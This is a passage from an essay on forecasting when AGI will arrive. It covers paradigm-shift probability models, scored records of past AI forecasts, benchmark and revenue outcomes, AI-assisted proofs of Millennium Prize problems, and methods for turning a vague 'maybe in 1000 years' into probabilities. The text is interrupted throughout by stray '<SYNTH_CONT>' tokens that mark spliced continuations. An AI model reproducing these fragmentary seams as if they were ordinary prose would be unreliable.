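| One shift, then five years | 43% | 36% | 52% | 81% |
| Two successive shifts, then five years | 11% | 13% | 27% | 74% |

Lindy's law gives lower chances of a single shift but a slightly higher chance of two. When the rate is unknown, a quick first shift suggests the rate is high, which makes a quick second shift more likely.

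Disagreement about LLMs matters most when their replacement would be slow to arrive and mature, because a change in p moves the total by that change multiplied by F₁ − F₂. If one shift is enough and works at once, a person who doubts LLMs (p = 0.2) and a person who trusts them (p = 0.8) give similar totals, 72% and 85%. If AGI needs two shifts and five years of development, they give 27% and 74%.

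Two people who doubt LLMs equally can disagree almost as much. With p = 0.2, the total is 72% if one shift is enough and works immediately, and 27% if AGI needs two shifts and five years. This helps explain why researchers who think a discovery is missing give such different dates for AGI.

The time a paradigm takes to mature also matters a great deal. With one shift, F₂ at ten years is 59% if development takes two years, 43% if it takes five, and 20% if it takes eight. If a new paradigm needs the nine to fourteen years that the post's author calculated for LLMs, AGI within ten years by this route is very unlikely or impossible, unless the discovery has already happened.

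Davidson also tried models in which AGI requires several achievements in sequence. AGI was much less likely in the first decades of research under these models, but about as likely by 2036 as in his other models, because he left open how many of the achievements researchers had already completed by 2020. Someone who thinks AGI needs two more ideas should likewise allow for the possibility that one of them has already been published.

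F₁ can be lower than 90%, even for someone who trusts present methods. In April 2025, *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) gave a median of about 20 years until full automation of remote work, so Erdil's overall chance for the first ten years must have been below 50%. If F₁ at ten years were 45% and F₂ were 43%, p would barely affect the total.

### Forecasting an unknown invention

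These calculations all estimate how often big ideas arrive, because nobody can examine the missing idea to judge how hard it will be to find. The physicist David Deutsch has argued that predicting the content of future science amounts to creating it. Anyone who could have described the transformer in 2016 in enough detail to forecast its effects would more or less have invented it.

The author who argued with Byrnes concludes from this that guessing at probabilities for new science is nearly pointless. That goes too far, since an insurer can predict the number of house fires next year without knowing which houses will burn. But an insurer has records of many thousands of fires, while AI has had perhaps half a dozen paradigm shifts, and people can reasonably dispute which ones count. With so little data, anyone who is sure that the next shift will take three years, or sixty, is overconfident.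 Ord argues for this kind of uncertainty about the whole forecast, with a very broad range of timelines instead of short or long ones.

AI that does research could cause the biggest departure from past rates. Even if LLMs can't become AGI, they may help people find and develop what can. If AI doubled the speed of both discovery and development, ten years would contain twenty years of progress at the old rate. The chance of two shifts plus development within ten years would then rise from 11% to 50%. With p = 0.2, the total chance of AGI would rise from 27% to 58%.

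METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but that estimate covers well-specified tasks. Finding a new paradigm is among the most open-ended kinds of research, and in this year's tests of open-ended research, AI agents did the engineering well but rarely questioned their first approach. AI may therefore shorten the development of a new paradigm much more than the search for it. If AI halved the five years of development but did not speed up discovery, F₂ at ten years would rise from 43% to 57% with one shift, and from 11% to 20% with two.

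How much someone should expect LLMs to help find their replacement also depends on why that person doubts them. Someone who thinks LLMs lack a physical understanding of the world can still expect them to be excellent at computer science, and so to speed up the search. But someone who thinks LLMs can't come up with deep new ideas should expect much less help and give low values to both p and F₂.

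## How past forecasts turned out

Every predicted date for human-level AI that has already passed was too early. In the last few years, however, forecasters of specific AI achievements, such as a score on a test, have more often predicted dates that were too late than too early.

### Famous errors

In 1965 Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 1985 the best-known AI products were expert systems, which each gave advice on one narrow subject.

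The New York Times made the opposite mistake in October 1903, ten weeks before the Wright brothers flew. Samuel Langley's flying machine had just fallen into the Potomac River, and a Times editorial guessed that mathematicians and mechanics might need one to ten million years to build a machine that really flew. The paper based its guess on how long evolution would need to give a bird wings.

In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford told a scientific meeting that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". He was right about the method he was describing, firing particles at atoms, which used more energy than it released because most of the particles missed. But Leo Szilard, another physicist, read a report of the speech and soon thought of a different method, a chain reaction carried by neutrons. Enrico Fermi's team ran the first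 nuclear reactor nine years later. An expert can therefore be right that present methods won't work and still be badly wrong about the date.

These stories are poor evidence of how often experts err, or in which direction. People retell them because an eminent forecaster was badly wrong, and they don't retell an engineer's correct prediction that something would take thirty years. Measuring accuracy requires collecting forecasts regardless of how they turned out.

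### Predictions made between 1950 and 2012

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tried to assess past AI forecasts using a database of 257 predictions, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Over a third of those dates fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made.

Researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median of 2047 for HLMI, and LEAP's experts in 2026 gave a median of 2050 for AGI. These are the two best-known recent medians, and each was 24 years ahead. They fit the view, held by many people, that forecasters say "about twenty years" because it is close enough to be interesting but too far away for anyone to check soon. But the researchers surveyed in 2016 gave 2061, 45 years ahead, so this group at least hasn't always said twenty. The database also has a selection problem, since people who expect AI in 300 years seldom publish a prediction.

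Armstrong and Sotala misread a spreadsheet column when they reported that experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, a finding people still repeat. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts pointed out that the public spreadsheet never recorded who was an expert. The column they had misread described how each person had arrived at the prediction, and they acknowledged the mistake. The cluster at 15 to 25 years doesn't depend on that column, but the study doesn't show whether experts predict AI better than other people do.

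### The 2022 tournament

Forecasters have since begun to answer precise questions with deadlines, so others can score their forecasts. In the summer and fall of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which superforecasters and subject experts forecast risks from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other sources. In September 2025, the institute released a paper checking the short-range forecasts. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, both groups underestimated AI's progress on three tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts).

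The forecasts for the International Mathematical Olympiad were further off. The experts expected AI to win a gold medal in 2030 and the superforecasters expected it in 2035, but AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The superforecasters were invited because of their forecasting record, but they did worse than the experts on these AI questions. They had earned that record mostly by forecasting world events, where predictions are usually more accurate if they assume slow change.

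### Forecasts for 2025

A survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, gives a more favorable picture. Its 421 respondents made their forecasts around the start of 2025 for the end of that year. Epoch AI compared their median answers with the actual outcomes.

| | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human experts) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
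| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 55%, soon 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, soon 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

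The group was almost exactly right on two tests, somewhat too optimistic on one and too cautious on two others. The year was hard to forecast because OpenAI's o3 results changed two of the starting scores while the survey was open.

The respondents' revenue forecasts were much less accurate, partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure that used OpenAI's revenue as of August 2024. Epoch AI calculates that the true starting point was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents also expected revenue only to double or triple, when it grew almost fivefold. Even tripling from the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

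The AI Digest had recruited its respondents mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030. People who follow AI that closely may predict next year's test scores better than the average expert. As might be expected of such a group, they also predicted a much larger rise in Americans' worry about technology than occurred.

### The expert panel so far

LEAP's panelists have been less accurate about test scores. In late 2025 the institute asked them about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% by the end of 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33% of the problems from one calendar quarter.

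That quarter's set had only 15 problems, according to a reader who commented on the institute's post, so 33% means five correct answers. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would get five or more out of 15 about 5% of the time. Luck could explain the result, especially since the question counts the best score among many models. But the institute says the question will resolve at 33% or higher, so the median forecast for 2026 was much too low even if the score was lucky.

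| Question | Forecast | Outcome so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), end of 2026 | 14% (experts) | 33% around the end of 2025 |
| FrontierMath, 2030 | 75% (experts) | 94% by September 2026 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts) | 3.1 hours on May 8, 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

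The time horizon forecast is a weaker example than it looks. When the survey opened on April 20, the record was 1.5 hours. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a measurement of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. The record had doubled within three weeks, while the experts' forecast of 3.4 hours for the end of 2026 allowed eight months for it to more than double. The final 2026 figure can't be below 3.1 hours, so the forecast will be either about right or too low.

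The whole table is also biased toward forecasts that were too low. A forecast for the end of 2026 can be settled early only if AI passes it early. Suppose a panel is perfectly calibrated, so that half of its medians will turn out too low and half too high. A check in the middle of the year will find several forecasts that AI has already beaten and none that it has clearly failed to reach, because a shortfall can't be confirmed until the deadline. This bias can't explain an error as large as the one on FrontierMath, where AI passed the 2030 forecast about four years early. But it makes the 2025 survey, whose questions all had the same deadline, a fairer test than any list of early surprises.

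### Todd's comparison

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compares several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, while AI experts did better but still underestimated it. He finds that company leaders were the main group that was too optimistic, though only slightly, and that reading their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have worked well.

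He also reviewed his own forecasts. In March 2025 he had published an article arguing for a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and critics accused him of believing the companies' hype. He now judges that about three of the article's statements about the end of 2026 are on track and that three or four underestimated the pace of progress. He also made five formal forecasts as a LEAP panelist from August 2025. Three outcomes fell within his range or are heading there, while scores on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro went far above it. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and it scored 40% by the end of 2025.

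He gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether the faster trend would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also projected low scores by adding points, when multiplying works much better. If a score has risen from 2% to 10% in a year, adding another eight points gives 18%, while multiplying by five again gives 50%. Scores can't keep multiplying as they approach 100%, so this method only suits low scores.

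Todd's comparison is useful but informal. He chose which forecasts to include, graded his own article and had to interpret loose remarks by company leaders. Three out of five outcomes inside his ranges is also a good result if those ranges ran from the 25th to the 75th percentile, as LEAP normally asks, because only half of outcomes should land inside them. Both misses were in the same direction, which is more informative, but they aren't independent. Faster progress in AI reasoning would raise scores in both mathematics and programming, so the two misses may reflect one error.

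He and most other forecasters correctly expected that AI would have no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

### The Millennium Prize problems

Mathematics produced the largest errors. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous open questions, the Millennium Prize problems. According to Todd, more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved problem of that kind. In summer 2025, LEAP asked its panel whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave a 60% chance by the end of 2040. A quarter of the experts gave more than 81%, and another quarter gave less than 30%.

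AI did so twice within a year and a half, first with the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on September 8, presented a proof by an internal system that smooth fluid motion can break down in finite time. The company had set the system to work on all six remaining Millennium Prize problems, and the researcher Noam Brown said, "We didn't expect it to solve any," according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

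The second was the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved with Claude. He released the proof, written in Lean, on November 20. A computer can check every step of such a proof and still be checking a proof of the wrong statement. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers ruled this out within about a day:

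- Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.
- Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and obtained the same exported proof.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem he proved is exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several separately written checkers accepted the proof. Two of them come with a mathematical proof that they cannot accept a false one.

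According to Alpöge's own statement, quoted at length by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Claude did much more than routine work. Alpöge had been combining two ideas in a simplified setting and found the right place to apply them to the real problem. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, stresses that an exceptional mathematician guided the work for months and that AI could not have done it alone. That matters for a forecast of AI working independently, but not for LEAP's question, which also covers substantial help.

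In July, the Metaculus forecast for a proof of the hypothesis was in the 2040s, and just before the announcement it was about 2035. Mowshowitz adds that many users don't keep their forecasts up to date, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier. Claude was no more accurate, giving a 0.05% chance of a proof within a 40-day window.

In early 2025, Demis Hassabis said Google DeepMind might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium Prize problem. His timing was close for AI in general, although OpenAI solved one first. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, had to decide whether the remark was a chief executive's exaggeration or real information. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he says it influenced him more than anything else. He put the chance by 2030 at 40%, twice the panel's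 median of about 20%.

Mayland may still score worse than the panel, even though his judgment was better. LEAP's question resolves only when the Clay institute reports a solution, and the institute requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years after that, and general acceptance by mathematicians. The process took seven years for the Poincaré conjecture, the only problem solved before 2026. Alpöge released code instead of a traditional paper (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*), so his two years may not have started. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), where lower is better. If Clay recognizes either solution by the end of 2030, Mayland's 40% scores 0.36 and the panel's 20% scores 0.64. If recognition comes later, he scores 0.16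 and the panel 0.04.

The forecast's detailed conditions also make the panel's error smaller than it seems, because some experts may have expected AI to solve a problem by 2030 but Clay to take longer to confirm the solution. This explains less of the 2040 figure, which allowed ten more years for confirmation.

Wording affects forecasts on Metaculus too. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) had only 17 forecasters, and their median date in mid-2026 was December 2035. To count, AI must work without people and the proof must appear in a peer-reviewed journal. On *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, a question by the user isinlor (2020), 230 forecasters put the chance at 38% in late 2025. These forecasters thought it fairly plausible that AI would beat people to the next problem, but nearly everyone was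 surprised by how soon it happened.

People can overcorrect after a surprise like this. Bettors on a prediction market had put the chance that someone would settle P versus NP, another of the seven problems, before 2028 at 5%. Within a week of the surprise, they had raised it to more than 50%. Mowshowitz, who expects fast progress, thought 5% was too low but still called the jump an overreaction.

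### Forecasts that proved too fast

Other forecasts expected too much. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades prominent predictions, had settled five by August 2026 and counted four as misses:

- Geoffrey Hinton's warning in 2016 that AI would soon make radiologists obsolete
- Elon Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025
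- Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code in 2025
- Sam Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025

The one forecast that came true was a gold medal at the 2025 mathematical olympiad. The site is little known and picks what it calls the loudest predictions, so its 20% success rate doesn't describe company leaders in general. The misses also differ in size. Amodei's March 2025 forecast covered the next three to six months, and by December Andrej Karpathy was leaving most of his code to agents. That fits the rule of reading "six months" as up to eighteen. Hinton's forecast missed by much more. His deadline was about 2021, and hospitals still employ radiologists.

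Murphy and colleagues note that leaders of the top AI companies have given dates from 2026 to 2029 for human-level or superhuman AI. Most of those dates are still to come.

Self-driving cars are a well-known case of a technology arriving later than forecast. In 2012 Sergey Brin of Google said ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. In April 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. By April 2025 Waymo, then the only company selling fully driverless rides in the United States, was providing about 36,000 a day. Murphy and colleagues estimate that this was 0.27% of the country's ride-hailing trips.

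Forecasters still disagree about how fast driverless taxis' share of rides will grow. The median LEAP expert expected 7.3% in 2027, which would require the share to triple every year, and 20% in 2030. Mayland expected it to double every year, reaching 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030. He thinks AI's abilities grow faster than they are put to use, like a battery that charges faster than it discharges, because a company with a working car must still build thousands of them and win approval city by city. If he is right, driverless taxis will spread more slowly than LEAP's experts expect, even though AI will advance faster in mathematics than they predicted.

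### From milestones to AGI

When AI passes a test sooner than a forecaster expected, she may or may not have reason to change her date for AGI. Suppose that in 2025 she expected AI to pass a hard mathematics test in 2030 and to reach AGI in 2050, and AI passed the test in 2026. She may conclude that AI is advancing five times as fast as she thought, which shortens the 25 years to AGI to five and moves her date to 2030. Or she may conclude that the test was easier for AI than she had assumed and is weak evidence about the rest of human work, and so keep 2050. She can't tell from the test result alone which conclusion is right.

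Accurate forecasts of AI test scores have not shown who is right, those who expect AGI soon or those who expect it late. Epoch AI explains that people can expect AGI late without expecting slow progress on tests. Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil disagree mainly about how well test scores measure progress toward AGI, so a correct forecast of next year's scores would support both equally.

Radiology shows how a test can mislead. Reading scans is the easiest part of the job to test, but radiologists also talk to other doctors, decide which scans a patient needs and take responsibility for the diagnosis.

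Superforecasters expected AI to beat their own group on a forecasting test called ForecastBench by 2028, two years earlier than experts did. But Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that many of them thought the milestone would mean little. The test has many questions about weather, sports and finance, where access to data helps most, and it compares AI with a single set of human forecasts from 2024. Developers also get many attempts, so one model might pass by luck. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the objections are reasonable, and the same people made them while giving the early date.

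Revenue is better evidence of AI's usefulness than test scores are, because customers pay only for what they find useful. Even a group of forecasters that mostly expected human-level AI soon underestimated AI revenue by half. If AI were getting better at tests without becoming more useful, we would expect them to have overestimated it. This supports the view that the gains on tests carry over to real work, though a product can earn a lot by doing parts of many jobs without being able to do all of any one job.

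The record of AGI forecasts is lopsided because, until AGI exists, only forecasts that were too early can be proven wrong. Simon's failed in 1985, but a forecast of 2100 can't fail until AGI arrives early or 2100 passes. The long list of failed early dates would therefore look the same whether AGI is two years away or two hundred. When AGI arrives, all forecasts of later dates will fail at once, as the forecasts of 2035 and 2054 did in mathematics this fall.

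Scoring forecasts of AGI requires agreement on whether it has arrived, but AGI has several definitions, and one system can meet some and fail others. Nobody has yet scored an AGI forecast as correct under a definition that the field accepts, so no person or group has a record of predicting AGI successfully.

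## How to weigh "maybe in 1000 years" against a trend

Nobody has a record of predicting AGI successfully, so readers can't settle the dispute by checking who has predicted it best before. A researcher who knows the field well remarks, without explaining the number, that general AI will come "maybe in 1000 years". A forecaster extends METR's measurements, showing every step, and concludes that AI will complete month-long software tasks around 2028, which isn't a forecast of AGI. To compare the two claims, readers have to turn each into a probability of AGI by a given year.

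### What the speaker may mean

Someone who says "maybe in 1000 years" may be giving a real estimate. Or they may mean that they see no path from today's AI to AGI, that AGI won't arrive in their lifetime, or that they would rather not discuss the question.

These meanings lead to different forecasts. "Not in my lifetime" covers only the next forty or fifty of those thousand years. If the speaker just wanted to change the subject, the remark isn't evidence about AGI. "I see no path" describes what the speaker knows, so it is evidence about AGI only if researchers say it less often when a breakthrough is near. Suppose they say it 60% of the time when a breakthrough is less than ten years away, and 90% of the time when it is further off. Hearing it should then lower a 25% chance of AGI within ten years to 18% (0.25 × 0.6 divided by 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.9).

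People can turn a vague impression into a number without noticing. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes how people answer a hard question by substituting an easier one. For example, when told that a student read fluently at age four, most people guess a college grade average that is about as impressive, although early reading and college grades are only weakly related. Similarly, someone asked when AGI will arrive can easily answer how far away it feels instead, and use "a thousand years" to express a feeling of great distance.

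The interviewer can also supply the number, an effect called anchoring. In a typical experiment, researchers ask some people whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000, and ask others the same about $30,000. Both groups then estimate the average price. Kahneman and Klein would expect the estimates to differ by as much as $35,000, half the gap between the two suggested figures. An interviewer who asks "a hundred years or a thousand?", as Gates did, may anchor the answer in a similar way.

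The word "maybe" adds more uncertainty. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favor, and was surprised that a reader at the State Department took the phrase to mean much lower odds. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Kent later proposed a chart of fixed meanings, in which "probable" meant 75%, give or take 12 points, and "possibility" covered everything between impossible and certain.

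The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues found a similar problem in reports by the United Nations' climate panel, which uses "very likely" for chances above 90% and "very unlikely" for chances below 10%. Volunteers who read sentences from the reports took both phrases to mean chances much closer to 50%, even when they could look up the definitions. Printing the numbers next to the words helped.

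"Maybe in 1000 years" is harder to interpret than any of these phrases, because both the chance and the date are vague. One speaker may mean that AGI has a 30% chance of ever arriving, most likely around the year 3000. Another may mean that it will almost certainly exist by then and could come much sooner.

### Questions that turn the remark into a forecast

A few follow-up questions would remove most of the ambiguity:

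- What would the AI have to be able to do?
- What chance do you give it within 10 years, and within 50?
- What chance do you give that it never arrives?
- What is missing, and why can't present methods supply it?
- What could AI do in the next two years that would change your mind?

The questions about chances give points on a curve, which others can compare and combine. Asking for a year as well is useful because the two forms of the question produced medians 17 years apart in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. If someone says "basically zero", they could mean 5% or one in a million, so the interviewer can ask whether they would rather bet on AGI within ten years or on drawing the only red ball from a bag of a hundred balls.

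The last two questions matter most for weighing the remark. A researcher who answers "models can't learn from a single example, and I'd change my mind if one did" has given a reason others can examine and a test AI can pass or fail.

### What the number implies if taken literally

If nobody asked the follow-up questions, a reader can still work out what the remark would imply under stated assumptions. Suppose AGI has the same small chance of arriving every year and the average wait is 1000 years. The chance that it arrives within *t* years is then

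1 − e^(−t/1000)

That is 1% for ten years and about 10% for a hundred.

Or suppose the speaker means a median of 1000 years but could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. A log-normal distribution can express this. With a median of *m* years and a standard deviation of *s*, measured in powers of ten, the chance within *t* years is

Φ((log₁₀ t − log₁₀ m) / s)

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations from its center. With *m* = 1000 and *s* = 1, ten years is two standard deviations below the median and a hundred years is one.

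| Interpretation | Chance within 10 years | Within 100 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constant yearly chance, average wait of 1000 years | 1% | 10% |
| Median of 1000 years, s = 1 | 2% | 16% |
| Median of 1000 years, s = 0.5 | 0.003% | 2% |
| "Not in my lifetime": 10% within 45 years, constant yearly chance | 2% | 21% |

So even a literal estimate of a thousand years doesn't usually mean a zero chance within ten. The exception is the third row, where the speaker is fairly sure the true wait is within a factor of about three of the estimate. Halving *s* cuts the ten-year chance from about 1 in 44 to about 1 in 30,000 without changing the median. The near-term forecast therefore depends almost entirely on how sure the speaker is, which the remark leaves out. A small *s* is also hard to defend, because few of the reasons people give for expecting a long wait support such a precise estimate.

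### Why to average chances and not dates

Suppose a reader has four expert forecasts, with medians of 5, 25, 100 and 1000 years. Each is log-normal with *s* = 0.5, so each expert sees about a two-thirds chance that the wait is within a factor of three of their median.

A reader who thinks each expert is equally likely to have the right model should average the experts' probabilities of AGI by a given date. This follows from the rules of probability, and AI Impacts pools its survey answers the same way.

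The four experts' chances of AGI within ten years are 73%, 21%, 2% and almost zero, which average to 24%. No similar rule supports averaging their expected waits. That average is 283 years, which none of the four expects, and almost all of it comes from the longest wait.

| Experts included | Average of medians | Chance within 10 years | Within 100 years | Pooled median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
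| All four | 283 years | 24% | 60% | 51 years |
| Without the 1000-year expert | 43 years | 32% | 79% | 24 years |
| Without the 5-year expert | 375 years | 8% | 47% | 118 years |

Leaving out the skeptic cuts the average time until AGI by 85% but raises the chance of AGI within ten years only from 24% to 32%. The skeptic has more effect on the long-range forecast. The middle 80% of the pooled distribution runs from about 3 to 1,400 years from now with all four experts, and from about 2.5 to 205 years without the skeptic.

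The estimated chance of AGI within ten years depends much more on the expert who expects it in five years than on the one with the longest forecast. Leaving out the five-year forecast lowers the chance to 8%. So for anyone planning for the next decade, it is more useful to check whether the shortest forecast is sound than to argue over whether to count the longest.

### How much weight each forecaster deserves

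The example gives the four experts equal weights. This is a reasonable start because Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for deciding whether AI researchers' knowledge or superforecasters' skill should count for more. Readers can then test how much other weights would change the answer. The ten-year chance is 27% if the skeptic counts half as much as each of the other experts, and 19% if the skeptic counts twice as much. That difference won't matter for many decisions.

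People who share their evidence should count for less than their number suggests. For *n* forecasters whose errors have a correlation of ρ, the number of independent forecasters who would be equally informative is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten people whose errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5 provide less information than two independent people. This applies both to forecasters who all extend METR's curve and to skeptics who all learned their objections from the same critic.

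The weight a reader gives an expert can also depend on the question. A researcher who has spent years finding out where neural networks fail has useful evidence about whether present methods are enough, but may have no special knowledge of how long a replacement would take. A reader can therefore give the researcher's doubts a lot of weight and the thousand-year estimate very little. Suppose the reader would give AGI a 60% chance within ten years if present methods were enough, and 10% if they weren't. If the researcher's doubts lower the reader's confidence in present methods from 80% to 50%, the overall chance of AGI within ten years falls from 50% to 35%. The reader can make that substantial change without accepting the researcher's date.

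### When expert intuition deserves trust

An experienced researcher's hunch might still be better than any calculation. Nurses in intensive care units for newborns sometimes recognize a dangerous infection before the blood test comes back positive. When researchers studied some of these nurses, the nurses couldn't at first explain how they did it. Through careful interviews, the researchers identified the signs the nurses were using, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. So the lack of a stated reason isn't enough to dismiss an expert.

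Kahneman, who had spent his career studying experts' failures, and Klein, who had studied their successes, expected to disagree about such cases. They ended up agreeing that an expert's intuition deserves trust only under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable signs of what will happen, and the expert must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. A nurse sees many sick infants and finds out within days which ones had infections. Someone who predicts political events decades ahead has neither reliable signs nor quick feedback. Philip Tetlock's long study of such predictions found that highly educated experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

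In *Competence in experts* (1992), the psychologist James Shanteau listed professions in which researchers had found real expertise and others in which they had found little. Chess masters, test pilots, livestock judges, physicists and insurance analysts did well. Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts did badly. Shanteau argued that earlier researchers had disagreed about experts largely because some studied people who predict behavior, while others studied people who work on stable problems like those of physics.

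Forecasting AGI is much more like the second group of professions than the first. It concerns a single event that hasn't happened, in a field that changes every few months, and no forecaster has had feedback on it. Larrick and Feiler write in *Expertise in Decision Making* that experience provides accurate feedback only if the task is predictable. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, found strong theoretical grounds to expect poor predictions of AI's arrival. That argument doesn't depend on their comparison of experts with non-experts, which was based on a misread spreadsheet.

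AI researchers are skilled at other tasks. A researcher who has trained hundreds of networks may predict quite well whether an experiment will work, because the answer comes within days. Kahneman and Klein call such uneven skill fractionated expertise and think it is normal. Auditors, for example, can be good at checking accounts and much worse at spotting fraud. People have trouble noticing where their skill ends, so a researcher may feel as sure about the year 3000 as about next week's experiment. That confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, because it often reflects how well a person's information fits together rather than how good the information is.

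The same test counts against people with short timelines. A company researcher who feels that AGI is two years away has no more feedback on that feeling than the skeptic has. Superforecasters have the same problem. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, notes that even excellent forecasters can't repeatedly predict, check and improve when the questions take years to resolve.

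### What skeptics and trend forecasters can miss

Poor conditions for intuition usually favor a simple formula. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared experts' judgments with those made by formulas. The formulas were more accurate in 63 studies, the experts in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference. Formulas do well when the evidence is weak because they use it consistently, while a person may judge the same case differently on different days.

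A forecast of AGI based on a trend lacks some of what made those formulas work. Kahneman and Klein say a formula needs a measurable outcome, a body of similar cases, and conditions that are unlikely to change enough to make it obsolete. A forecast of next year's time horizon roughly meets these requirements, because METR has measured many earlier models. But there is no earlier case of AGI, and nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to it.

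The main advantage of the trend is that people can find out where it went wrong. An 80% time horizon of 3.1 hours in May 2026, doubling every 135 days, would reach about 20 hours by May 2027. If METR then measured only 8 hours, the doubling time over that year would have been about 267 days, not the assumed 135. At that pace, the forecast date for month-long tasks would move from mid-2028 to mid-2030. No measurement in 2027 could correct "maybe in 1000 years" like this, because that remark includes no prediction for 2027.

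A trend also lasts only as long as its causes do. AI progress depends on spending, chips and researchers' ideas, and the curve doesn't show when one of these will run short. Belief in the trend can even be one of its causes. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, an observation about computer chips that became a plan the whole industry followed. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", since a company that didn't keep up with the curve would fall behind its rivals. Something similar may be happening in AI, where companies buy chips partly because they expect steady progress. If so, the trend could continue longer than its technical causes alone suggest, but it could also slow quickly if investors lost confidence.

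Skeptics are well placed to notice what the trend doesn't capture, because they know which promising ideas failed and which abilities no test measures. Many also have no product to sell, though they may have a rival method to defend. But someone who knows many reasons why a method should fail may not have checked whether it still fails in the newest models, and an accurate objection can be out of date within a year.

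Both sides could use the premortem, a method Klein developed. A team imagines that its plan has already failed, and each member takes two minutes to write down why. People think of more problems when they treat the failure as certain. Someone who trusts the trend could imagine that it is 2045 and AGI still hasn't arrived, and explain why. A skeptic could imagine that AGI arrived in 2029 and explain how. If the skeptic quickly thinks of a believable explanation, a forecast of a thousand years with little uncertainty is probably too confident.

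### Ord's case for wide timelines

In *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord (2026) argues that most people should respond to lasting disagreement among experts by adopting a wide range of dates instead of choosing between short and long timelines. He forecasts transformative AI, meaning AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away. He puts the chance within five years at about 1 in 5.

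Ord gives transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by about 2029 and a 10% chance of arriving after about 2126, so he gives some weight to both the earliest forecasts and the thousand-year ones. On a log scale, the early half of this range roughly matches a log-normal distribution with *s* = 0.5, as in the four-expert example, while the late half is wider, closer to *s* = 0.7.

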